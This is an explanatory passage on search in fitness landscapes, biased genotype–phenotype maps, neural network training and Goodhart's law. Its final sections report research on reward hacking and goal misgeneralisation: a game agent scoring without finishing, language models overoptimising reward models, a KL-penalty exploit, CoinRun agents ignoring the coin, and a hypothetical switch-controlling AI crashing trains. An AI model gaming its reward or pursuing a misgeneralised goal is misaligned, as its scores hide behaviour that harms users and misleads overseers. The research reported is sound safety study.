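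A comparable map for the virus behind Covid-19 has no open direct path. Fifteen mutations in the spike protein separate the original strain from the Omicron BA.1 variant, and they could have occurred in about 1.3 trillion orders. Krug and Oros cite an experiment in which none of these orders increased binding to human cells at every step. Since the virus still reached BA.1, it must have taken an indirect route or gone through a step that weakened binding, unless selection favoured something besides binding.

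### A quarter of a million versions of one enzyme

The largest test of Wright's worry so far is the antibiotic experiment from Andreas Wagner's group, reported in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023). *E. coli* needs the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), which the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine letters of DNA encode three neighbouring amino acids in the enzyme that affect resistance. The group used CRISPR gene editing to produce nearly all 262,144 versions of those nine letters in living bacteria. Since most versions ruin the enzyme, they gave the bacteria an unrelated spare gene for the same job and switched it off before the test. They then grew all the versions together in trimethoprim, in six parallel cultures, and sequenced the DNA before and after. They measured each version's fitness by how much its share of the population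 grew or shrank.

About 93% of the versions did not work. Papkou and colleagues discarded those with no working neighbour and analysed the largest connected network left, which had 135,178 genotypes. It contained 514 peaks, and 408 of them were less fit in the drug than ordinary *E. coli*. The 74 highest peaks all had one of two similar amino acids in the middle position, and walks that reached them ended with at least a hundred times the normal resistance. Unlike the high peaks in the NK model, these peaks were no closer together than genotypes picked at random.

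Papkou and colleagues simulated a million adaptive walks from random starting points, and 76.5% of them reached one of the 74 high peaks, despite the many poor peaks where they could have stopped. The successful walks were short, averaging fewer than six mutations. In a more realistic simulation, where mutations could compete within a population and populations could occasionally cross valleys, 73.1% reached a high peak.

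The median low peak has an adaptive basin of 28 genotypes, while the median high peak has one of 93,597, or 69% of the network. On average, a genotype has about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and only two to low ones. The middle amino acid seems to explain much of this difference. Of the walks that ended on high peaks, 78% began by acquiring one of the two favourable amino acids at that position, after which the other two positions only had to add to that gain. The DNA codes for these two amino acids are also very similar, which helps to join the basins of the 74 peaks into practically one.

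### How typical is DHFR?

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the simulation and got almost the same figure, 76.4%. When they restored the genotypes that Papkou and colleagues had discarded, the number of peaks rose to 4,055, and 69.1% of walks reached the highest 14%. They chose 14% because the 74 high peaks were 14% of the original 514.

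They then ran the same test on five other measured landscapes. Across all six, the share of walks that reached the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. It always exceeded 14%, so walks ended at higher peaks disproportionately often, but DHFR's figure does not hold generally. In House-of-Cards landscapes, the share was about 25%.

Li and Zhang also found that the DHFR network is much less rugged than its discoverers, Papkou and colleagues, had said. Papkou's team had multiplied the 18,029 working genotypes by the House-of-Cards probability of 1/28, which gives 644 peaks, and concluded that the real total of 514 was close to the maximum for a random landscape. Krug and Oros did the same calculation. But a working genotype is always fitter than any non-working neighbours, so its chance of being a peak is higher than 1/28. When Li and Zhang randomly shuffled all the network's fitness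 values, they got 5,913 peaks on average, more than eleven times the real number. Shuffling only the working genotypes, which may be the fairer comparison, gave 1,487.

| Landscape | Genotypes measured | Peaks | Peaks as a share of the number after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, all genotypes | 261,382 | 4,055 | 43% |
| DHFR, connected network | 135,178 | 514 | 9% (35% if only working genotypes are shuffled) |
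| Ribosome binding site, *E. coli* | 197,890 | 2,388 | 27% |
| Transfer RNA, yeast | 4,176 | 85 | 27% |
| Spike protein, SARS-CoV-2 | 32,739 | 135 | 7% |
| Fluorescent protein, sea anemone | 8,192 | 75 | 13% |
| Protein GB1, *Streptococcus* | 149,362 | 182 | 9% |

Ruggedness explains much of the variation in the model landscapes but less in the real ones. In Rough Mount Fuji landscapes with nine DNA sites, the share of walks that reached the top 14% of peaks fell from 96.3% to 26.4% as Li and Zhang increased the random part. The fluorescent protein's landscape has only an eighth as many peaks as a shuffled version would have, yet walks did worst there, at 32.4%, not much better than in a House of Cards landscape.

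Papkou and colleagues attributed their result to the large basins of the high peaks. Li and Zhang found that higher peaks had larger basins in all six landscapes, with the strongest correlation, 0.97, for the same fluorescent protein. A large basin therefore does not guarantee that a walk starting in it will reach its peak. A genotype can belong to the basins of a high peak and several low ones, and basin size does not measure how often walks from that genotype reach the high peak.

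Wagner's group has since mapped landscapes where most adaptive walks fail to reach a high peak. Three proteins in *E. coli*, called CRP, Fis and IHF, control hundreds of genes by attaching to short stretches of DNA beside them. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, varied eight letters of each protein's binding site and measured how strongly the protein could then suppress a nearby gene. The three landscapes have between 2,154 and 2,453 peaks, about as many as shuffled versions of the same data. Westmann and colleagues counted a peak as high if it allowed stronger control than a natural binding site known to work well. Such peaks made up 2.8%, 7.4% and 8.1% of the total, and 10%, 15% and 13% of adaptive walks reached one. Simulated populations of only 100 reached one more often, 18% to 21% of the time,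 because they could sometimes drift off a low peak.

These landscapes may be somewhat smoother than they look. Random measurement errors create false peaks, as Li and Zhang point out, and between a third and a half of the possible genotypes are missing from the data. Still, the walks succeeded almost three times as often as on shuffled landscapes, so the real landscapes have some useful structure. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues reported that the landscape for another *E. coli* regulator, TetR, was also both rugged and easy to navigate. Each of these experiments covers a handful of positions in one gene or binding site, and nobody has measured what happens when thousands of positions can change.

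### A high peak or one particular peak

Since neither the number of peaks nor the size of their basins predicts where searches end, Srivastava and colleagues propose to measure the endings directly. Their navigational ruggedness is

R = 1 − Σ P(peak) × f(peak)

where P is the probability that a search ends at a given peak, f is that peak's fitness as a fraction of the highest peak's, and the sum covers all peaks. A value of zero means that every search reaches the maximum.

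Take three peaks with relative fitnesses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and suppose that 50%, 30% and 20% of searches end at them. Then

R = 1 − (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.18

On average, searches reach 82% of the best possible fitness. If they ended at each of the three peaks equally often, the average would be only 73%.

R has to be calculated separately for each starting point and each kind of search, and it also depends on the scale used for fitness. In House-of-Cards landscapes, allowing more letters per position increases R if fitness values follow a bell curve and decreases it if they are spread evenly. Because R is an average, very different sets of outcomes can have the same R. Suppose that only 10% of searches reach the best of the three peaks, 90% reach the one at 0.8 and none end at the worst. R is again 0.18. A breeder who needs any decent result would prefer this to the earlier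 case, where 20% of searches ended badly, but a breeder who needs the best genotype would be only a fifth as likely to get it.

In larger landscapes, the gap between the chance of a good result and the chance of the best one becomes extreme. In the earlier example of 200 genes in 100 pairs, a walk that starts at a random point and chooses at random among the available improvements leaves each pair in its best state five times out of six and at the second-best peak otherwise. The overall result is therefore usually good, but the chance that all 100 pairs end in their best state is (5/6)¹⁰⁰, about one in 80 million.

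Papkou and colleagues saw the same contrast in DHFR. They ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 starting genotypes, and walks from the same start reached a median of 31 different high peaks. The most frequently reached peak accounted for 36% of walks on average. An observer could predict with fair confidence that a population would become highly resistant, but usually not which resistant genotype it would reach.

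Which of the 74 peaks the bacteria have reached makes little difference to a doctor prescribing trimethoprim, but it matters if the drug changes. Chemists have made a modified form of trimethoprim, and some of the amino acids found at the high peaks protect bacteria against it while another does not. Two populations that were equally successful against the original drug could therefore fare quite differently against the new one.

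## Which of many equally good solutions a search finds

All 74 high peaks in the DHFR landscape give strong resistance, so selection for resistance has little effect on which one a population reaches. Many large design spaces likewise contain a great many solutions that score about equally well, and the outcome depends on how common each solution is and which one the search finds first.

### Many genotypes, few phenotypes

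RNA is a chain of four kinds of bases, and it folds when some of them pair up. The pattern of pairs is its secondary structure, which software can predict from the sequence. The roughly 1.1 trillion RNA sequences of length 20 fold into only 11,219 structures. An equal split would give each structure about 98 million sequences, but most sequences fold into a few of the structures. The most frequent structure of length 20 has about ten billion times as many sequences as the least frequent, according to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, and for length 100 the estimated gap is more than 50 orders of magnitude. Biologists call this uneven distribution phenotype bias. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports it in models of RNA folding, protein folding and the self-assembly of protein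 complexes.

Sequences with the same structure often form a neutral network, a connected set of genotypes that all produce the same phenotype. A population can drift across such a network one mutation at a time without changing its phenotype. The idea goes back to the biologist John Maynard Smith. *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* recounts his 1970 argument that for proteins to evolve smoothly, a working protein with N neighbours needs at least one that works as well or better, so more than 1/N of the neighbours must work. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, so this requirement is modest, and a neighbour of a working protein is more likely to work than a random sequence is.

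Neutral networks can be huge. One network for RNA of length 20 contains 460,557,583 sequences, and single mutations lead from it to 8,639 other structures, about three-quarters of all that exist.

### The arrival of the frequent

A population on that network has thousands of alternatives within one mutation, but it doesn't meet them equally often. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, derived how long a population takes to find a given structure. In a population spread widely over its neutral network, the median time in generations is

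T = 0.69 / (N L μ φ)

Here N is the population size, L the length of the sequence, μ the mutation rate per letter and φ the proportion of mutations from the network that produce the structure. The denominator is the number of mutants with that structure that arise per generation. With 100 individuals, 20 letters and one error per 100,000 letters copied, a mutant arises every 50 generations. The population finds a structure in about 350 generations if a tenth of mutations produce it, and in about 35 billion generations if a billionth do.

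Schaper and Louis ran simulations with these settings. Discovery was slower than the formula predicts, because neighbouring sequences tend to have similar neighbours, but the discovery time was still roughly inversely proportional to φ. The populations found the most frequent structures in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they had still missed over 42% of the structures one mutation away from the network, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than 10¹³ generations.

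They then tested whether a population would evolve a structure that mutations often produce or a fitter one that they rarely produce. A population of 1,000 started on a neutral network of 1,932 short RNA sequences, from which 6.7% of mutations led to one improved structure and 0.15% to another. No single mutation connected the two improved structures, so each was a separate peak. The more frequent structure usually took over the population, even when the rarer one was much fitter.

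A new beneficial mutant takes over a population with a probability of about twice its fitness advantage, and otherwise dies out by chance. Since the first structure arises 45 times as often, the second needs about 45 times the advantage to be the one that takes over half the time. In the simulations, the frequent structure took over even more often than this rough calculation predicts when mutation rates were low, because a population that stays on one genotype for a long time keeps producing the same few mutants. At high mutation rates, the population found the rarer structure fairly regularly. But a 45-fold difference in frequency is much smaller than the differences between structures of length 20, where the fittest may never arise.

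The same thing happens in Dawkins's biomorphs, a model of body shape in which a computer program draws branching stick figures from nine whole numbers that serve as genes. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, drew all 46 million figures within a limited range of gene values and found that far more genotypes produce simple figures than complicated ones. In their simulations, a frequent and moderately fit figure could also take over before a rarer and fitter one.

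### Why abundant forms tend to be simple

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues studied shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles, as a model of proteins that join into larger complexes. The genes specify which sides of which tiles stick together. Any shape made of exactly 16 tiles had the highest fitness. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations.

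Symmetric shapes appeared more often because many more genomes produce them. A symmetric shape reuses the same few joints, so it needs fewer instructions, and the rest of the genome can vary freely. Selection can't have favored symmetric shapes, because all the 16-tile shapes were equally fit.

Johnston and colleagues explain the general principle with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey that has to type a 1,000-digit string of alternating zeros and ones must get 1,000 keystrokes right. If the typewriter instead runs whatever the monkey types as a computer program, 21 correct keystrokes are enough, because they can spell out an instruction to print "01" 500 times. Genes are more like the program than the printout. For a broad class of maps from instructions to outputs, the probability that random instructions produce an output p satisfies

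P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where K(p) is the approximate length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants of the map. If a is 1, every extra bit of description halves the maximum probability. This tendency of a search to find solutions with short descriptions more often than complex ones is called simplicity bias. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be rare, but a complex one can't be common.

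Natural molecules fit the pattern. About three million secondary structures are possible for RNA of length 30, and a database of functional RNA from living things contains 17,603 of them, mostly simple. Structures that are common among random sequences are also common in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, since selection may favour simple structures too. But it would be a coincidence if selection produced nearly the same frequencies as random sampling. Johnston and colleagues don't expect the bias to matter much for traits that depend on many genes, where populations already contain plenty of variation in every direction.

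### Plateaus that open paths and plateaus that trap

So far, neutral networks have mostly hidden the best solutions, but they can also lead to them. Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022), in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, gave every phenotype in several models a random fitness, as in a House of Cards model, except that genotypes sharing a phenotype had the same fitness. They then picked a starting phenotype and a target at random, made the target the fittest, and checked whether some path led to it without losing fitness. To find out how much the neutral networks mattered, they also shuffled phenotypes among genotypes, which breaks up the networks.

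| Model | Average genotypes per phenotype | Chance of a path | Chance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, length 12 | 40,000 | 97% | 38% |
| Proteins folded into a 5 × 5 square | 13,000 | 99.5% | 10% |
| Proteins folded into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube | 160 | 67% | 0% |
| Proteins of length 20, free to take any shape | 5 | 0.4% | not tested |

In the last model, the networks are too small for a search to get far, and nearly 98% of sequences do not fold properly. In a model of self-assembling tiles, which has only 14 phenotypes, shuffling raised the chance from 91% to 95% because it made neighbours of phenotypes that were not neighbours before.

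Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, explain how the networks help. In a House of Cards, where fitness is assigned at random, a genotype with 27 neighbours has a 1/28 probability of being fitter than all of them, which would make it a peak. By the same reasoning, a neutral network that borders ε other phenotypes is a peak with probability 1/(ε + 1). The RNA network with 8,639 neighbouring structures would have only a 1 in 8,640 chance of being a peak. Large networks usually border many phenotypes, so a population is unlikely to get stuck on a large network with low fitness.

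Simulated RNA populations do use these paths. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* (Goldbach, Martin and Wagner, 2026) simulated evolution on random landscapes for RNA of length 12, and over 80% of populations found the highest peak.

Adaptive walks in biomorphs rarely reach a chosen target. In *Adaptive landscapes across multiple scales*, Srivastava (2024) gave biomorphs more fitness the more they resembled a target figure. A path that never lost fitness existed for about 94% of the pairs of start and target, but only 0.5% of simulated adaptive walks between those pairs arrived. On average, 68% of walks ended on local peaks, and 32% were still wandering after a million steps on neutral plateaus with few exits, which biologists call entropic traps. Walks fail partly because a biomorph gene can change by only one unit at a time, which leaves each figure with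 few neighbours. The local peaks were still fitter on average than about 90% of all figures, and complicated targets became easier to reach when Srivastava accepted figures with a few mismatches.

### Why large networks seldom get stuck

Training a neural network can fail in the same way as an adaptive walk, by stopping at a local minimum of the loss, where every small change to the parameters increases the loss. Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) examined small networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* and found that flat points with a high loss tended to be saddles, and that the higher the loss, the more directions led down. Researchers had once expected local minima to be a serious obstacle for large networks, but these results were closer to the situation Fisher had described to Wright.

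Spare parameters also make solutions easier to find. One linear equation in three unknowns has a plane of solutions. Fitting n examples exactly imposes n conditions, so a network with many more than n parameters typically has a large surface of solutions instead of a few isolated points. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how easily training finds one. They gave 50,000 small photographs random labels, so a network could only memorise them, and standard training still reached a perfect score on those photographs. On new photographs, such a network does no better than chance.

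Low-loss solutions also tend to be connected. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starting points. The loss rose steeply along the straight line between the two trained networks, but they found a path with a single bend along which it stayed low. These regions resemble neutral networks in biology, although the functions along the path differ and only their training scores are nearly equal.

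A large network trained on ordinary data usually reaches a low training loss, although small networks can get stuck and gradient descent still fails on problems such as parity. The more important question is therefore which low-loss solution training reaches. Some parameters fit every correctly labelled photograph in the training set but fail on new ones, and training rarely finds them.

### What random parameters compute

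One explanation is that neural networks have the same bias as RNA. Johnston and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with random parameters mostly computed simple functions, and stochastic gradient descent found particular functions about as often as random sampling did.

A single artificial neuron is small enough to work this out exactly. Suppose that it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve around zero. There are 16 possible rules for turning two such inputs into a yes or a no, and these are some of their shares:

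| Rule | Share of random draws |
|---|---|
| Always yes | 27.7% |
| Always no | 27.7% |
| Yes if the first input is 1 | 4.8% |
| Yes if at least one input is 1 | 4.2% |
| Yes only if both inputs are 1 | 1.5% |
| Yes if exactly one input is 1 | 0% |

The two rules that ignore the inputs account for more than half of all draws. Simplicity only roughly predicts how often the other rules are drawn, since "at least one" is no simpler than "both" but is drawn almost three times as often.

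Now add two training examples: the answer is yes when both inputs are 1 and no when both are 0. Four rules fit these examples perfectly. If we draw random neurons until one fits, it copies the first input 31% of the time and the second input 31% of the time, and it follows "at least one" 27% of the time and "both" 10% of the time. In general, for any function f that fits the data,

P(f given the data) = P(f) / (sum of P(g) over all functions g that fit)

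The training data rule out the functions that don't fit, and the map from parameters to functions settles the odds among those that remain.

### Volume or the optimiser?

That formula describes random sampling, and researchers disagree about how well it describes gradient descent. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the parameter space that fits the training data, by a wide margin, also works on new data. If so, almost any training method would find good solutions. Chiang and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2022. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes their experiments, which used a method called Guess & Check to draw random parameters until a network fit the training examples. On very simple tasks, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

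Small differences in the shape of a minimum can produce enormous differences in volume. If one minimum is twice as wide as another in every direction, its volume is 2^N times as large, where N is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, a minimum only 0.1% wider in every direction has about 10⁴³⁴ times the volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites measurements in which researchers deliberately produced bad solutions by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. These solutions occupied much smaller volumes than good ones. However, a great many narrow minima could together take up more space than a few wide ones.

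Other experiments contradicted the hypothesis because random networks that fitted the training data did badly on new data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in simple settings, the hypothesis fails for networks that are wide relative to their depth and holds for networks that are deep relative to their width.

The amount of training data may explain the conflicting experiments. Guessing is practical only with few examples. If a random network's answers were coin tosses, it would take about a billion draws to fit 30 yes-or-no examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoided this limit with a technique from physics that estimates how many parameter settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. In binary networks of several designs, gradient-based training had an advantage over random sampling,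 but the advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Presumably many poor solutions fit a small training set, and gradient descent is better than chance at avoiding them, while a large training set rules most of them out for both methods.

This is probably the best current reading, but the evidence comes from networks far smaller than a language model. If volume mostly determines which solution training finds, changing the optimiser will make little difference, and engineers who want a different solution would have to change the data or the architecture instead.

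### Equal scores, different behaviour

The four rules that fit the two training examples above give different answers when only one input is 1. Underspecification is this situation on a larger scale, where many solutions score equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting parameters of the final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on an ordinary test. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model can do well on the ordinary test by answering yes whenever two sentences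 share most of their words, and this shortcut gives the wrong answer on few of the training examples.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in image recognition, medical imaging and other fields. Among 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and more than 2 on pixelated ones. Eye disease classifiers that agreed on images from familiar cameras differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

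BERT is old, and current language models have no trouble with the doctor and lawyer example. More varied training data rule out more shortcuts. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 pre-training runs of language models with up to 410 million parameters, ten at each of five sizes. Apart from a few outlying runs, the random seed usually made little difference to how training went. But underspecification still occurs. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tasks such as counting and addition, again changing only the seed. When they tested the models on longer sequences than those in training, the scores could fall into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing, so that an average over seeds would describe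 neither group.

The two results are compatible because PolyPythias measured mostly familiar abilities, while the length tests deliberately went outside the range of the training data. Developers of the largest models usually can't afford to repeat a full training run, so they see only one of the possible outcomes and have to guess at the rest.

### Simple targets and complicated ones

The bias helps a search find a simple target far more often than the target's share of the possible designs would suggest, even if other designs score just as well. In the tile simulations, each of the 17 most symmetric 16-tile shapes took over in nearly 2% of runs on average, while each of the other 16-tile shapes took over in about one run in 19 million on average.

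A search can miss a complicated target because simpler solutions score just as well. If probabilities lay exactly at Johnston and colleagues' upper limit, with a equal to 1, a target that takes ten more bits to describe than a simpler solution would be about a thousand times less likely to be found. More training data of the same kind doesn't change these odds, because both solutions fit it. An example that the simpler solution gets wrong rules that solution out. Suppose the target for the neuron is "both". After the first two examples, random sampling finds it 10% of the time. A third example, in which only the first input is 1 and the answer is no, raises this to 23%, and a fourth, in which only the second input is 1, raises it to 100%. But someone has to think of those examples or collect data varied enough to include them by accident.

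How complicated a target is also depends on the system that represents it. "Exactly one input is 1" is impossible for a single neuron but easy for a small network with one more layer. Pre-training can make a similar difference, as it did when it let a single added vector per layer produce dozens of scripts. A target region may also contain so many complicated solutions that the search is likely to find one of them, even though each is improbable. This may be why accepting a few mismatches helped with the biomorphs. The bias is most harmful when only one complicated solution will do and every training example also fits a simpler one. The system will then probably get a perfect training score but follow the simpler rule on all other inputs.

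## When the quantity being optimised is only a proxy for the target

A population stuck on a low local peak has failed to reach the higher scores available. A search can also score very well and still miss the target, because the score is only a proxy for it. Drift, extra dimensions and large neutral networks can help a stuck search, but when the proxy is wrong they only raise the proxy score further.

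A proxy is a quantity that a search uses to score designs and that differs from the target someone cares about. If V is a design's value to that person and U is its score, the error is X = U − V. The score is a proxy if X varies between designs, since a constant error would not change their ranking.

Training can produce the wrong result in two ways. In reward misspecification, the score rewards the wrong thing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions a program that learned to get a high score in a racing game without finishing the course. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right, but the system learns to pursue something that only coincided with the target in training, much as animals can follow cues that no longer lead to food or mates. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), a system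 with a misspecified reward keeps scoring highly while it misbehaves, whereas a system with a misgeneralised goal loses reward once conditions change. Measuring the reward again after training would therefore expose a misgeneralised goal but not a misspecified reward.

### Goodhart's law in numbers

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It goes back to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. The harm a proxy does depends mainly on how its errors are distributed.

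Suppose that V and X are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of a million draws from such a curve is 4.86 on average. The proxy adds two of these curves together, so its standard deviation is √2, and the best proxy score among a million designs is about 4.86 × √2 = 6.9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a score is real, which for means of zero is

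E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The two variances are equal here, so the winning design's score is half true value and half luck, about 3.4 each. Someone who could see V directly would have found a design worth 4.86.

The proxy overstates the winner's true value, but the search still helps, and a longer one would help more. The winner's true value is 2.3 with a thousand candidates and 4.3 with a billion. The proxy does become worse at distinguishing between candidates as scores rise. Its correlation with true value is 0.71 across all designs but only about 0.2 among those that score above 6.9. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case because the true value keeps rising even as the correlation approaches zero.

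Now give the error a heavy tail, so that extreme values are rare but not negligible. Let its size exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, and let it be positive or negative equally often. The true value of the winner is then roughly as follows:

| Candidates | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | less than 0.05 |

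With a million candidates, the winner typically has a proxy score of about 90, nearly all of it error. A search that stops at a hundred candidates finds a much better design than one that tries a million. The heavy-tailed error's larger variance, 3 instead of 1, is not the main reason, because with a bell-curve error of the same variance, the winner among a million candidates would still have a true value of 2.4.

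Kwa and colleagues proved a general version. As the threshold t rises, the average true value of designs that score above t falls back to the average for all designs, if

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors add up to a huge number, almost always just one of them is huge;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

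In the limit, the search is then no better than picking a design at random. They also proved a contrasting result for independent errors with very light tails, where Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, selecting on the proxy then raises the true value without limit.

Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising a model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is small when the new model gives nearly the same probabilities to its outputs as the old one. The penalty also fails when the tails are heavy, because a model can produce an output with an enormous reward t about c/t of the time and behave normally otherwise. This raises its average reward by about c however large t is, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

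Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models (networks that predict which answers people would prefer), with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked close to a bell curve, and a deliberate search for strange text with an extreme reward found little. This is mildly reassuring, but light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. The theorem about light tails also requires the errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice.

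When the error depends on the true value, optimising the proxy can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which extra optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a strong case in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low, and the true value falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. Harm can also occur when the true value and the error follow bell curves. If the true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each point gained on the proxy lowers the true value by a quarter of a point on average, starting from the first step of the search. This can't happen when the true value varies more than the error.

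### One wrong entry

A proxy can also be wrong about only a handful of designs. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls two railway switches, with a train approaching each. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns) and 0 (both turn and crash). Suppose the system has the same values, except that it values the crash at 1. It agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it will crash the trains if it optimises well.

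They proved that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, one disagreement is enough to allow this kind of catastrophe. If people regard k states as perfect, it takes k + 1 disagreements (provided people's values take at least three different levels). With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so a system could agree with people on 99.9999% of them and still choose the worst.

The theorems prove that such a proxy exists, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. A random mistake would usually affect a mediocre setting and raise it to an unremarkable value. The theorems also assume unlimited optimisation. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit it, such as the quantiliser, which picks at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best. With 20 switches and one wrong entry, a quantiliser that used the top 1% would choose the crash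 about once in 10,000 times.

### Reward models under pressure

To study this in language models, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of true value that they could consult millions of times. Human judges were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

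The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

when they picked the best of n answers, and

R = d(α − β log d)

when they used reinforcement learning. In the first formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains have gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

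Independent bell-curve errors can't produce such a decline, because with them the true value keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to optimisation pushing answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, but the team found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have now supplied one, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain in true reward that anyone can get grows roughly as

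√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Without noise in the labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward with M. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or to √M fitted much worse.

More data therefore increases the safety margin very slowly. In the simplest version of the formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only 40%. For a search that picks the best of n answers, K is about log n − 1, so the number of answers worth searching grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Searching beyond that number adds nothing or does harm.

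Other evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites findings that larger reward models give better true scores, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion one when trained directly on preferences. It also cites a finding that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more, getting a higher proxy score and a lower true one. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same rise and fall in the true score occurs across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows this over-optimisation, but each round helps less. In both experiments the gold model stands in for human judges, so neither captures any further gap between what those judges prefer and what is true.

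### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward has no fault. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The computer generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

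The trained agents reliably reached the coin. When the team moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, so only the goal had failed to carry over.

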